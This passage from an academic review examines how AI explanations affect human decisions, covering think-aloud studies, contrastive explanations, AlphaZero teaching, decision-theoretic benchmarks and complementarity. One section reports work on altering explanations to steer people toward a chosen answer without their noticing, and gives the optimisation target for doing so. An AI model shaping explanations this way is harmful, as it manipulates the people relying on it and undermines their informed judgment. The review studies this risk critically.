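People can also learn something false this way. The biased classifier in the experiment by Colin and colleagues distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Someone unfamiliar with the animals who trusted its heatmaps would come to believe that an animal in front of a certain background is a wolf. Most people know too much about animals to accept this, but on a discovery task they may not know enough to reject a false rule.

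In Chen and colleagues' diagram, expansion changes a person's intuition at the next step, so its benefit can appear in later cases. An experimenter can test for expansion by removing the model and measuring how well people do alone. To test for activation, the experimenter has to keep showing the explanation and check whether people overrule wrong predictions more often than right ones.

### What people said while they decided

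*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Valerie Chen, Liao, Wortman Vaughan and Bansal, observed people as they reasoned about explanations. The 26 participants were mostly well educated and experienced with machine learning. Half used census profiles to judge whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The others read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a model's prediction and an explanation, while thinking aloud.

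For eight of the cases, the explanation was a set of LIME scores, shown as bars or highlighted words. For the other eight, it was the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the correct answer.

The researchers identified three kinds of intuition that led people to override the model:

- **Intuition about the outcome** is a direct opinion about the answer. One participant ignored the prediction for a truck driver because they believed that hauling private goods pays well.
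- **Intuition about features** covers relevance and mechanism, but participants also combined features. Some inferred a person's career stage from age, education and occupation, and objected that the model gave age too little weight.
- **Intuition about AI limitations** concerns when models tend to fail. Participants distrusted predictions that seemed to rest on gender, and predictions for which the model had got similar cases wrong.

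The last kind is partly outside H as Chacha Chen and colleagues define it, because a general belief about models' weaknesses would be equally useful for loans and biographies.

The paper reports results separately for each task and each combination of right and wrong initial answers. Adding up the results shows where the two types of explanation differed.

| | Feature scores | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|
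| Correct final answers when the model was right | 114 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| Correct final answers when the model was wrong | 16 of 78 | 34 of 78 |
| Correct answers to those 78 cases before seeing the model's output | 31 of 78 | 38 of 78 |

Participants overrode a correct prediction 16 times when shown similar examples and 16 times when shown feature scores. With similar examples, their initial answer had been wrong every time, and most said the prediction conflicted with their intuition. With feature scores, their initial answer had been right in six of the 16 cases. They gave up these correct answers, which matched the model's prediction, mainly because they objected to something in the explanation, such as the exact size of a weight. The activation route can fail in this way because an accurate prediction can come with a score that looks slightly off.

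Feature scores did more harm when the model was wrong. Participants had answered 31 of these cases correctly on their own, but abandoned the right answer in 18. In eight of the 18, they said their own intuition was weak, and in six they found the explanation agreeable. In the remaining four, they disagreed with the explanation but followed the prediction anyway, so people may recognize a bad explanation and still not act on it.

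Similar examples mostly prevented this loss, but participants still caught slightly fewer of the model's errors than they had alone. The most effective signal was a pair of examples that the model had got wrong. Participants saw such a pair in 23 of the 78 cases where the prediction was wrong, and never when it was right. They answered 20 of those 23 cases correctly, compared with 14 of the other 55. The signal depends on the correct answers to the examples, so Theorem 2 doesn't rule out this benefit.

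Some participants also learned from the examples. One first thought the subject of a biography was a psychologist, then noticed that a similar biography mentioned the same organisation, worked out that the organisation had to do with teaching, and switched to "teacher". This resembles expansion, though it happened within a single decision and nobody tested whether the learning lasted.

With similar examples, participants got about 71% right on both tasks, compared with about 61% alone and 62.5% for the model, so they achieved complementary performance on the cases in the study. But the study deliberately included extra model errors. On new data, the models were 80.8% accurate for income and 75.4% for biographies. If participants had handled right and wrong predictions as well as they did in the study, but with errors at their normal rate, they would have scored about 80.7% and 75.8%, which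 is no real improvement on the models alone. People might behave differently with a more reliable model, but the study doesn't establish that they would outperform one.

The paper suggests that people who know little about a task benefit most from signs that the model is unreliable. The five participants with the lowest unaided accuracy improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with similar examples, but they would have got 62.5% by accepting every prediction. The sample is very small, and thinking aloud probably made people pay more attention than they normally would. The researchers advise treating the quantitative results as exploratory.

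### Selecting reasons that people consider relevant

If people's beliefs about relevance help them judge predictions, a system could collect those beliefs in advance and use them to edit the explanation. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Selective Explanations* with a classifier that labelled film reviews positive or negative. They trained it on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was 85.2% accurate. LIME chose ten words to highlight in each review.

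The system first asked people which words mattered in ten sample reviews. A small model then learned from their answers to predict whether they would consider other words relevant. The interface greyed out highlighted words that the model classed as irrelevant, such as "this" or "cast".

A system can only use people's beliefs if it has a good way of finding out what they are. In the first study, 118 people judged 20 reviews, half of which the classifier got wrong. One group saw the original explanations, and the other two saw explanations based on their own input. Selecting explanations this way had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.09), and people who had listed relevant words freely did slightly worse than the rest. They had named only 11 different words on average, compared with 52 in the group that responded to the model's highlights, and their most common choices were all words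 of praise. The small model made poor inferences from this input, and "best" and "like" were among the words it most often greyed out.

The second study used the majority opinion of the people who had responded to highlights, so its 161 participants didn't have to provide any input. For randomly chosen reviews, selection raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced agreement with wrong predictions from 44.4% to 31.5%. For the 20 reviews from the first study, selection again had no significant effect, and the trend was slightly negative. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set, since participants' mistakes in the first study were concentrated in two of its reviews. Their explanation is plausible, and random selection is the better test, but the evidence for a benefit still comes from one comparison between groups of about 40 people.

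The size of the benefit also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The figures imply that selection raised accuracy from 55.6% to 68.5% on reviews the classifier got wrong, and from 93.6% to 95.1% on those it got right. If people were as accurate on each kind of review when the classifier made errors at its normal rate, selection would raise their overall accuracy from 88.0% to 91.2%, a gain of about 3 points instead of 7.

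Selection may have worked by changing which answer the highlights supported. On reviews that the classifier got wrong, the share of highlighted words that pointed to the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. People know which words express praise or disappointment, so their input adds information about f that the model alone can't provide. A reader could benefit by noticing which colour was more common, without thinking about the model's reasoning, because the earlier participants had in effect already done some of the checking that the activation route requires.

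This approach would probably fail on the hotel reviews. Most people don't expect a city's name to indicate a fake review, so a filter based on their beliefs would grey out "Chicago". Readers would lose a valid clue and the chance to learn from it. For people who want to discover something from a model, Lai and colleagues suggest emphasising surprising features instead. They add that such features should also be verifiably correct, and people's beliefs can't establish that.

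Selecting which parts of an explanation to emphasize can also make it less faithful to the model. Participants in both studies said they understood the model better with selected explanations, although the display played down some of the words the model had used. Neither study tested whether participants could predict the model's output. Lai and colleagues showed the played-down words in grey so that they stayed visible. For debugging, they suggest keeping the full explanation and marking the relevant parts.

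### Anticipating a person's mistake

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) modelled people's beliefs to teach them. Most explanations give reasons for the model's choice, but a **contrastive explanation** gives reasons for that choice over a particular alternative. The researchers used the alternative that people were likely to prefer.

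Participants had to choose the best of seven forms of exercise for a fictional person. One was Natalie, who is 62 and inactive, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation for recommending pilates covers its intensity, its benefits and whether Natalie would enjoy it. According to the contrastive explanation, many people would choose resistance training for her, and it may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

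The system produces these explanations in four steps:

1. A task model recommends an exercise, P.
2. A model trained on laypeople's unaided choices predicts the exercise they are likely to choose instead, Q.
3. The system compares P and Q on each consideration, such as intensity or flexibility.
4. A language model, GPT-4, turns the differences into a short text and fills in facts that the reader may not know.

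For the comparison, the system calculates

Δⱼ = wⱼ (mⱼ(P) − mⱼ(Q))

Here mⱼ describes how well an exercise suits the person on consideration j, and wⱼ is the weight of that consideration. The weights come from the choices of an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement. Consideration j is a reason to prefer P if Δⱼ is positive, and the explanation leaves it out if Δⱼ is zero.

The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without assistance depending on their group, then five more alone. The table shows the share of correct answers on the last five questions, adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

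| Assistance during the 14 questions | Later unaided answers correct |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% |

People who had seen contrasts with the predicted answer did significantly better than those who had seen ordinary explanations, but the difference was small in practice, at 0.4 of a question out of five. Nobody tested whether it lasted. Comparisons with the unassisted group are less reliable, because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people with less than 20% accuracy from the assisted groups but not from the unassisted one.

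The study gives weaker evidence that predicting people's beliefs helped. The predicted alternative led to more learning than a random one, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Some participants answered before seeing the recommendation, so the system had their actual answers and didn't need to predict them. Yet they learned no more than participants who saw predictions of what an average person would choose. The benefit may come largely from comparing two plausible options. Buçinca and colleagues reply that even a random exercise was a fairly sensible alternative in this task, and they expect a model of each individual to do better than their model of the average person.

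Contrastive explanations didn't help people catch errors. The recommendations came from a simulated AI that was right 71.4% of the time. When it was wrong, it usually recommended the exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose by mistake, and the contrastive explanation compared it with an even worse one. People agreed with 58% of these wrong recommendations, whether the explanation was ordinary or contrastive. They were right in only 14% of these cases, while people who worked alone were right in 29%. Overall accuracy was 56% with the predicted contrast and 58% with ordinary explanations, both well below the AI's 71.4%.

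So the study supports expansion but not activation, and the expansion doesn't come from the model alone. When the simulated AI was right, its recommendation came from the expert's weights, and GPT-4 supplied further facts about exercise. The explanations therefore contained an expert's knowledge of f. An ordinary model trained on data might not provide knowledge as reliable.

### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

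Chess allows a better test of whether people can learn from what a model has discovered. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts that human players might not know. They kept those that another network could learn from examples and that human games didn't already capture well.

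Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's choices in such positions, then attempted new positions involving the same concepts. All four did better than before.

This is the clearest case of expansion so far, because the knowledge came from the model rather than a human expert. With only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's moves, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from familiarity with the puzzles. Moves were scored as correct if they matched AlphaZero's choice, so the study measured whether the players had moved closer to the model decision boundary, g. In chess this is a reasonable stand-in for better play, since AlphaZero is much stronger than the players. For a classifier of hotel reviews that is wrong 13% of the time, agreement with the model would be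 much weaker evidence of learning.

The grandmasters also knew an unusual amount about chess. AlphaZero's moves came without stated reasons, so the players had to work out the plan behind them. A beginner might learn nothing from the same moves. People who already know a lot may therefore gain the most from expansion, as long as their existing beliefs don't lead them to dismiss what they see.

### Whether people need to verify the answer

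Fok and Weld (2023) propose a simpler test in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation is useful for a decision only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the prediction is correct, and that showing how the model reasoned is not enough. They also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation. This would explain why complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either alone, is rare.

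The lawyer with the 40-page lease illustrates this view, since the highlighted sentence lets her check the answer. No set of highlighted words can do this for a hotel review, because the text doesn't settle whether the writer stayed at the hotel. The think-aloud study's results with feature scores fit this view, since participants who couldn't tell whether the scores made sense often deferred to the model.

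The framework of Guo and colleagues leads to a weaker condition. They value an explanation by how much it improves the expected result of a decision, and a decision can improve without anyone verifying the prediction. In one of their examples, a physician must decide whether to perform a biopsy. The biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth a fixed amount in between, which they later set at 0.5, so the physician should perform the biopsy if the probability of disease is above 50%.

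Suppose the physician looks at a scan and estimates the probability at 40%, but misses a faint shadow that would justify an estimate of 60%. If an explanation draws her attention to the shadow, she will perform the biopsy, and the expected value of her decision rises from 0.5 to 0.6. She still needs the biopsy because she doesn't know whether the prediction is right. She is in the same position as Guo and colleagues' misinformed agent.

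The disagreement depends largely on what counts as verification. Fok and Weld write "to the extent", so they could say that the physician has partly verified the prediction. Their claim is then hard to dispute, but it means little more than that explanations help people who can use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. If verification requires that people be able to confirm the answer, the claim is more informative but conflicts with the biopsy example. In the exercise study, people learned without getting better at catching the AI's mistakes, a benefit that has little to do with verification. This learning is outside the scope of Fok and Weld's argument, which concerns decisions made with a model's advice.

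Verifiability is still useful to look for when designing an explanation, because a person who can check the answer directly doesn't need to know how the model works or how often it fails. Without such a check, the explanation's benefit depends on whether the person's beliefs about the task are right.

### Using people's beliefs to win agreement

A system that can predict what will correct a person's mistake can also predict what will persuade them. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained models to predict how people combine a recommendation with its explanation. They then altered the explanations to steer people towards a chosen answer. In simplified form, the system picks the explanation

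e* = argmaxₑ P(person answers t | x, ŷ, e)

where x is the case, ŷ is the model's prediction and t is the answer that the designer wants.

If t is the correct answer, the altered explanation helps. If t is always the model's prediction, people will agree with the model more often, whether or not it is right. The designer may also choose t for other reasons, such as disadvantaging a particular group. Li and Yin found that people were easy to influence for good or bad purposes, and that they often noticed nothing unusual about the explanations.

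The activation route offers little protection here because it relies on people to object when a prediction rests on an irrelevant feature or a wrong relationship. If a system has information about which features people consider relevant, it can highlight those, even if the model used something else. A faithfulness test could expose the substitution.

Designers can cause the same problem unintentionally. They usually don't know the correct answer when a system is in use, so they may optimise for something they can observe, such as how often people accept its recommendations. The result would look like a success in an evaluation that measured only agreement or confidence.

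## Estimating how much an explanation could improve decisions

Evaluations that count correct decisions instead of agreement avoid this mistake, but they often show that the explanation made no difference. This result is hard to interpret because the explanation may have been poor, or the task may have left no room for any explanation to improve decisions.

### Null results

The most cited null result comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers. Many of the experiments had several conditions or measures, so they yielded 370 effect sizes, of which 142 (38%) involved an explanation. Later accounts sometimes confuse these numbers. Guo and colleagues, for instance, describe 370 studies, roughly half of them with explanations.

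The table gives the average effects and their 95% confidence intervals as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of the scores' standard deviation.

| Comparison | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

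AI improved people's performance by about the same amount with or without an explanation. Either way, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and more on factors that did seem to matter, such as the type of task.

The evidence doesn't fully support this advice. The experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. The average effect could be near zero because explanations helped in some tasks and did harm in others. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect varies in this way but had too few studies to detect it.

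*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same researchers, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. This time, people gained more from AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they warn that experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways. Generative models can also add facts about the subject to an explanation, which a heatmap can't do. In the minority of experiments that measured both people alone and AI alone, the combination still did worse on average than the better of the two (g = −0.35).

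### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues propose estimating how much an explanation could help before testing whether it does. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Specify the decision: the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the payoff for each action in each state, and data on how often each state occurs with each kind of case.
2. Compute the best expected score with and without information about the individual case.
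3. Collect people's decisions without the explanation, and compute how much of the available information these decisions leave unused.
4. Run a randomised experiment with and without the explanation, and compare its effect with the results of steps 2 and 3.

Steps 2 to 4 each produce one value:

theoretic value = R(X) − R(∅)

human-complementary value = R(X) − R(D)

behavioural value = B(with E) − B(without E)

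R(X) is the rational-agent benchmark for someone who sees the case, X. R(∅) is the best score for someone who knows only how common each state is, and who must therefore choose the same action every time:

R(∅) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

D stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, and R(D) is the score an ideal agent would reach if it saw only those decisions. B is people's average score in the experiment.

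An ideal agent that sees the case gains nothing from an explanation of it, so the explanation, E, appears only in the behavioural value. The theoretic value is the same for every explanation method. Guo and colleagues count this as an advantage because researchers can reject an unsuitable task before they build or test anything.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 invented hotel reviews differ only in whether they name the city and whether they name a specific place, such as a street. People have judged all of them without an explanation.

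| Kind of review | Reviews | Fake | People answered "fake" | Of these, really fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City only | 30 | 27 | 20 | 18 |
| City and specific place | 20 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Neither | 20 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Specific place only | 30 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 40 | 24 |

A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. Half of the reviews are fake, so anyone who gives the same answer every time scores 0.50 on average, which is R(∅). The ideal agent answers "fake" for the first and third kinds and "genuine" for the others. It gets 27 + 12 + 12 + 27 = 78 right, so R(X) is 0.78 and the theoretic value is 0.78 − 0.50 = 0.28.

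People were right about 24 of the 40 reviews they called fake and 34 of the 60 they called genuine. An agent that saw only their answers would do best to adopt them and would score 0.58. The human-complementary value is therefore 0.20. R(D) measures the information in people's answers, not their accuracy. If people had given the opposite answer every time, they would have scored 0.42, but the agent could have reversed their answers and still scored 0.58.

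Suppose an explanation shades the city's name wherever it appears, and people who see it score 0.64. The behavioural value is 0.06, or 30% of the possible 0.20 gain. If their score had stayed at 0.58, we could blame the explanation or the way people used it, because people could have improved by 0.20. If R(X) had been only 0.60, we would have learned little about the explanation from the same null result.

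Guo and colleagues also compute how much an explanation conveys by itself. An agent that saw the shading but not the review would score 0.70 by answering "fake" whenever the city's name was shaded. So 0.20 of the theoretic value is available from the shading alone, and the other 0.08 requires reading the review. The shading adds 0.12 relative to people's own answers, because an agent that saw both those answers and the shading would still score 0.70.

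The behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value. If people scored 0.40 without the explanation and 0.75 with it, they would gain 0.35, more than the 0.28 available to an agent starting from R(∅). Guo and colleagues treat such a result as a sign of poor task design, because just telling participants how common each state is could have improved their scores.

### Why similar cases have to be grouped

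Nearly every real review is unique, rather than one of four kinds, so each text in a finite dataset occurs with only one answer. An ideal agent that took its probabilities from such data would score 100%, even if the labels were random.

Guo and colleagues prevent this by grouping similar cases. They split the data in two, estimate how common each state is in each group from one half, and check the agent's score on the other half. They try different numbers of groups and, among the versions whose scores on the two halves differ by less than 0.01, keep the one with the highest score. The groups must also preserve all the information about the answer in the prediction and the explanation. Otherwise, the explanation might contain information that was lost in the grouping, and R(X) would no longer be an upper limit.

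Grouping also complicates comparisons between the benchmark and people, because someone who reads a full review may notice something the groups leave out and could in principle beat the benchmark. Guo and colleagues therefore advise showing participants the grouped cases in any experiment. They couldn't do this in their own reanalyses because the original participants had read the full reviews, so their benchmarks are best read as estimates of what a good reader could achieve rather than as strict limits.

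### Chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues illustrate the first three steps with hospital records and chest X-rays. The decision is whether to do the biopsy described earlier, with the same payoffs, and the disease is cardiac dysfunction, judged from blood tests. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of R(∅). They consider this value large enough for explanations to have potential.

They then compared LIME, SHAP, similar cases with the same prediction, and similar cases with a different prediction. The similar cases provided more information about the disease than the LIME and SHAP scores did, but all four provided far less than the full record. Most of the potential benefit would have to come from helping the physician extract more information from the X-ray.

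The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which would mean that the physicians' decisions contained almost no useful information. But Guo and colleagues simulated these decisions by applying a rule-based model to eight findings from radiologists' reports. A real physician might know much more, so the example shows how to do the calculation but not how much information physicians leave unused.

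### Reanalysing two experiments

The reanalyses use decisions by real people. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, all three kinds of explanation improved accuracy over the prediction alone:

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

Decisions had plenty of room to improve. People who saw only the prediction made decisions worth about 0.1 more than R(∅), and Guo and colleagues put this gain at about a fifth of the theoretic value. Taken literally, these rounded figures imply a theoretic value of about 0.5 and a benchmark close to 100% accuracy, which is implausibly high for a task on which Ott and colleagues' best classifier reached 89.8%. The rounding may be responsible, or grouping may not have removed all of the overfitting.

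The random heatmap, which contained no information about what the classifier had used, produced about 70% of the real heatmap's gain. A behavioural value is therefore little evidence of why an explanation helped. As with the real heatmap, greater agreement with the classifier could account for most of the gain. People who followed as many predictions as this group did, but chose which ones at random, would score about 67%, compared with 61.9% for people who saw no shading.

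The shading may have made the predictions look more authoritative or made people read more carefully. Either way, the choice of which words to shade accounts for at most about 0.03 of the gain, the difference between the real and random heatmaps. Guo and colleagues don't give a confidence interval for this difference, and the intervals for the two gains overlap. Without the random heatmaps, which serve much like a placebo in a drug trial, the whole 0.10 would have seemed to come from the explanation.

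The second reanalysis covers an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. One version of the explanations highlighted words supporting the model's preferred answer, another highlighted words supporting each answer, a third switched between these two forms, and a fourth used highlights chosen by an expert. Relative to a comparison group that saw the prediction and the model's confidence, the average change in accuracy was between 0 and 0.01 for books and between −0.02 and 0 for beers. The only clear effect was a 0.02 drop in accuracy on the beer reviews when the explanations highlighted words for both answers.

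Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure, because the explanations added almost no information about the correct answer beyond what people's own decisions already contained. The result also fits the framework of Chen and colleagues, because judging whether a review is positive is close to an emulation task, so people had little to learn about the answers.

But the procedure supports a weaker prediction than Guo and colleagues claim. They say an explanation that conveys little by itself can still lead people to information they had overlooked. In the chest X-ray example, the explanations also added little to the simulated decisions, but Guo and colleagues still saw potential because the records contained unused information. To predict a null result for the book and beer reviews, they would also need to show that people had already used most of the information in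 the text, or that the explanations would not lead people to the rest. They also made the prediction after the results were known.

### An audit for toxic training data

Guo and colleagues applied the same method to auditing a model. They trained one small language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. An auditor saw a prompt and a continuation generated by one of the two models and had to decide whether that model's training data was toxic.

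The explanation came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable pattern in the text. The auditor received descriptions of the one to five most important features. Qwen3-14B, a large language model, wrote these descriptions and also acted as the auditor.

For the ideal agent, the explanation's value rose until it included three features and then levelled off, because those features alone provided almost all of the available information. The language model gained nothing from one or two features, 0.02 from three, 0.03 from four and 0.04 from five. Since the fourth and fifth features gave the ideal agent almost no new information, the language model probably benefited from repetition of much the same evidence. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model failed to use much of the available information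 and suggest training as a remedy.

This comparison is weak evidence about human auditors. A person might understand the descriptions less well than the language model that wrote them, or might draw on knowledge that the model lacks. The instructions also differed between conditions, because they described the language model as a security analyst only when it was given features. This difference can't explain why the model's score rose with the number of features, but it could have affected the comparison with no explanation.

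The ideal agent also knows how often each feature accompanies toxic training data, because it has seen many labelled examples from these two models. A real auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to guess this from the descriptions.

### Testing whether people know something the model does not

A positive behavioural value doesn't imply complementary performance. Lai and Tan's heatmap raised people's accuracy by 0.10 but left it well below the classifier's. If people and the model see the same text, R(X) limits them both. In the worked example, a model that had learned the pattern perfectly would score 0.78, and no explanation could help people beat it unless they knew something that the two clues didn't contain.

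People often do have such knowledge. A doctor may have examined the patient while the model saw only the X-ray. Guo and colleagues test for it by treating people's decisions as extra evidence. With X now restricted to the model's inputs, they check whether

R(X, D) > R(X)

If so, people's decisions contain useful information that the model's inputs lack, and R(X, D) replaces R(X) as the benchmark.

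In the worked example, 20 reviews name both the city and a specific place. Eight are fake, so the ideal agent calls all 20 genuine and gets 12 right. People called five of them fake, and two of those five were. That is 40%, the same rate as in the whole group, so their answers add no information. If all five had been fake, because people knew that the restaurants mentioned had closed years earlier, the agent could have called those five fake and the other 15 genuine, and got 17 right. The benchmark would then rise from 0.78 to 0.83.

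Amin and colleagues describe a related method by Alur and colleagues (2024), which finds cases that one party can't tell apart and uses the other party's predictions to separate them. For example, a hospital could group patients who get the same score from the model for the same reasons, and check whether doctors' opinions predict which of them are ill.

Neither kind of test is conclusive. With only five reviews, people might have been right by luck. Grouping can also produce a false positive, because people may have noticed something in the text that was available to the model but left out of the groups. A negative result can be wrong too, because R(X, D) exceeds R(X) only if people's decisions would change the best action under the chosen payoffs. People's knowledge may be useless for choosing between two labels but useful for deciding whether to refer a case, as the confidence score was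 in the earlier example.

### When a team can beat both of its members

Private knowledge improves a team's decisions only if the team acts on it in the right cases. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, describe each case by three digits: whether the person was right at first, whether the AI was right, and whether the final decision was right. For example, 101 means that the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the final decision was right. A team achieves complementary performance exactly when

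P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001)

P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001)

The first condition means that the team beats the AI, and the second that it beats the person. Both follow from writing out each party's accuracy and cancelling the patterns they share. If the final decision always keeps an answer that the person and the AI agree on, the right-hand sides are zero. For the team to beat both, people must then keep their own answer against the AI more often when they are right than when they are wrong, and switch to the AI's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

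Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven sets of decisions by clinicians, who made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Three of the seven showed complementary performance. The knee-scan study did not. In that study, clinicians kept a right answer when the AI was wrong 202 times, and kept a wrong answer when the AI was right 238 times. With spinal X-rays, they kept a right answer 45 times and a wrong one 9 times, and their final decisions were 88% accurate, compared with 79% for their first answers and 78% for the AI. Some of this gain may have come from looking at each case twice.

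The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four unsuccessful cases and less accurate in all three successful ones. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. A simpler explanation is that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes for people to correct and gives more right answers for them to reject, so the first condition would be harder to meet even if people's behaviour didn't change.

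Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale in their 2024 meta-analysis. Teams of people and AI did better than the better of the two alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). They give an example from Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. People scored 55% alone on fake hotel reviews and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. They scored 81% alone on photographs of birds and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

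Amin and colleagues add a measure of how much new evidence an AI brings. Their overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They measure how informative each source is by its precision, τ, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. The new information in the AI's recommendation then has a precision of

(1 − λ)² / (1/τ_AI − λ²/τ_person)

Suppose the person's evidence and the AI's evidence each have a precision of 2, and the quantity to estimate has a variance of 1. The person alone has an expected squared error of 0.33. Ideal use of the AI's recommendation lowers this to 0.20 if the two share no evidence, to 0.27 if half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, and to 0.32 if 90% does. The AI alone is equally accurate in all three cases, so a developer can't tell from its accuracy how much it will improve a particular person's estimate.

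The calculation assumes that the person makes ideal use of the recommendation, while the conditions of Campagner and colleagues describe what a team has done. Neither shows whether an explanation would help people correct the AI. A team can also do without such corrections. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which a model estimated whether it or a person was more likely to classify each image correctly, and assigned the image accordingly. The team was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. But the model had to learn in advance which images people tend to get right.

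### What the procedure assumes

Guo and colleagues' procedure requires a known payoff, but the payoff in their biopsy example is invented, and doctors may weigh a missed disease differently for younger and older patients. When the payoff is uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest computing the theoretic value for every threshold, meaning the probability at which someone might switch from one action to another, and using the lowest result. This is too strict if it includes all possible thresholds. In the worked example, each of the four kinds of review has at least a 10% chance of being fake. A site that removed every review with more than a 5% chance of being fake would remove them all, so the information in the text would not improve its decisions and the lowest value would be zero. Researchers would have to limit the calculation to thresholds that somebody might plausibly use.

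The data must also represent the cases people will see in practice. An estimate from a sample with extra model errors, like the one in the think-aloud study, could greatly overstate what an explanation would add to a model that is usually right. The labels have to be accurate too, because the ideal agent treats them as the truth.

The procedure doesn't require a theory of people's task intuition, because it uses the decisions they make without the explanation instead. Decisions are also much easier to collect than beliefs. Jessica Hullman points out that developers can use the procedure before they show anyone the explanation. If people's decisions already contain most of the useful information, developers can skip the experiment to test the explanation.

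But people can make the same decisions for different reasons. Suppose two moderators give identical answers to the 100 reviews, but one is convinced that city names are irrelevant and the other has never thought about them. The human-complementary value is 0.20 for both. When the explanation shades "Chicago", the first moderator may dismiss the shading as a mistake by the classifier, while the second may start to look for the word. A researcher can't predict which of them will benefit without an assumption about how each will interpret the shading. Hullman argues that anyone who proposes an explanation method should supply a model of how they expect people to use it.

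## Designing a study that states, measures or removes intuition

Chen and colleagues proposed a simple model of this kind for one task and tested it on 242 people. They stated which beliefs they expected participants to hold, used a questionnaire to check who held them, and hid the feature names from one group so that its members couldn't apply those beliefs. The experiment has serious flaws, but it is a useful starting point because they tried to state, measure and remove task intuition.

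### The income experiment

Participants judged whether each of eight people earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave the person's education and age, a prediction supposedly from an AI, and an explanation that highlighted one of the two features. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves (a Wizard-of-Oz design) so they could control how each explanation related to what people believe.

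They assumed two beliefs. The relevance belief, R, is that education predicts income better than age does. The mechanism belief, M, is that income rises with both education and age.

The two features conflicted in every profile. Half the profiles described people aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree, and half described people aged 46 to 49 with only a middle-school education. Someone who holds R and M will expect the young graduates to earn more than $50,000 and the older people to earn less. The table shows the items about young graduates, and the predictions are reversed for the items about older people (B, D, F and H). Agreement is the share of answers that matched the prediction, among the 70 participants who held both beliefs.

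| Items | Prediction for the young graduate | Highlighted feature | Fits R | Fits M | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Above $50,000 | Education | Yes | Yes | 90.71% |
| C and D | Below $50,000 | Age | No | Yes | 25.00% |
| E and F | Below $50,000 | Education | Yes | No | 22.14% |
| G and H | Above $50,000 | Age | No | No | 83.57% |

Chen and colleagues compared A and B with each of the other three pairs, and all three differences were statistically significant. But they point out that two of these comparisons can't show that the explanation had any effect. In items C to F, the prediction was the opposite of what these participants would have guessed, so they would probably have rejected it even without an explanation. Items G and H have the same predictions and ages as A and B and differ only in the highlighted feature, so the explanation must account for the 7-point drop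 in agreement (p = 0.017).

The drop is small in absolute terms, from 127 of 140 answers to 117. Most of it comes from the answers about young graduates. Of the 70 participants, 60 agreed when the explanation highlighted education and 52 agreed when it highlighted age. For the older people, agreement fell only from 67 to 65.

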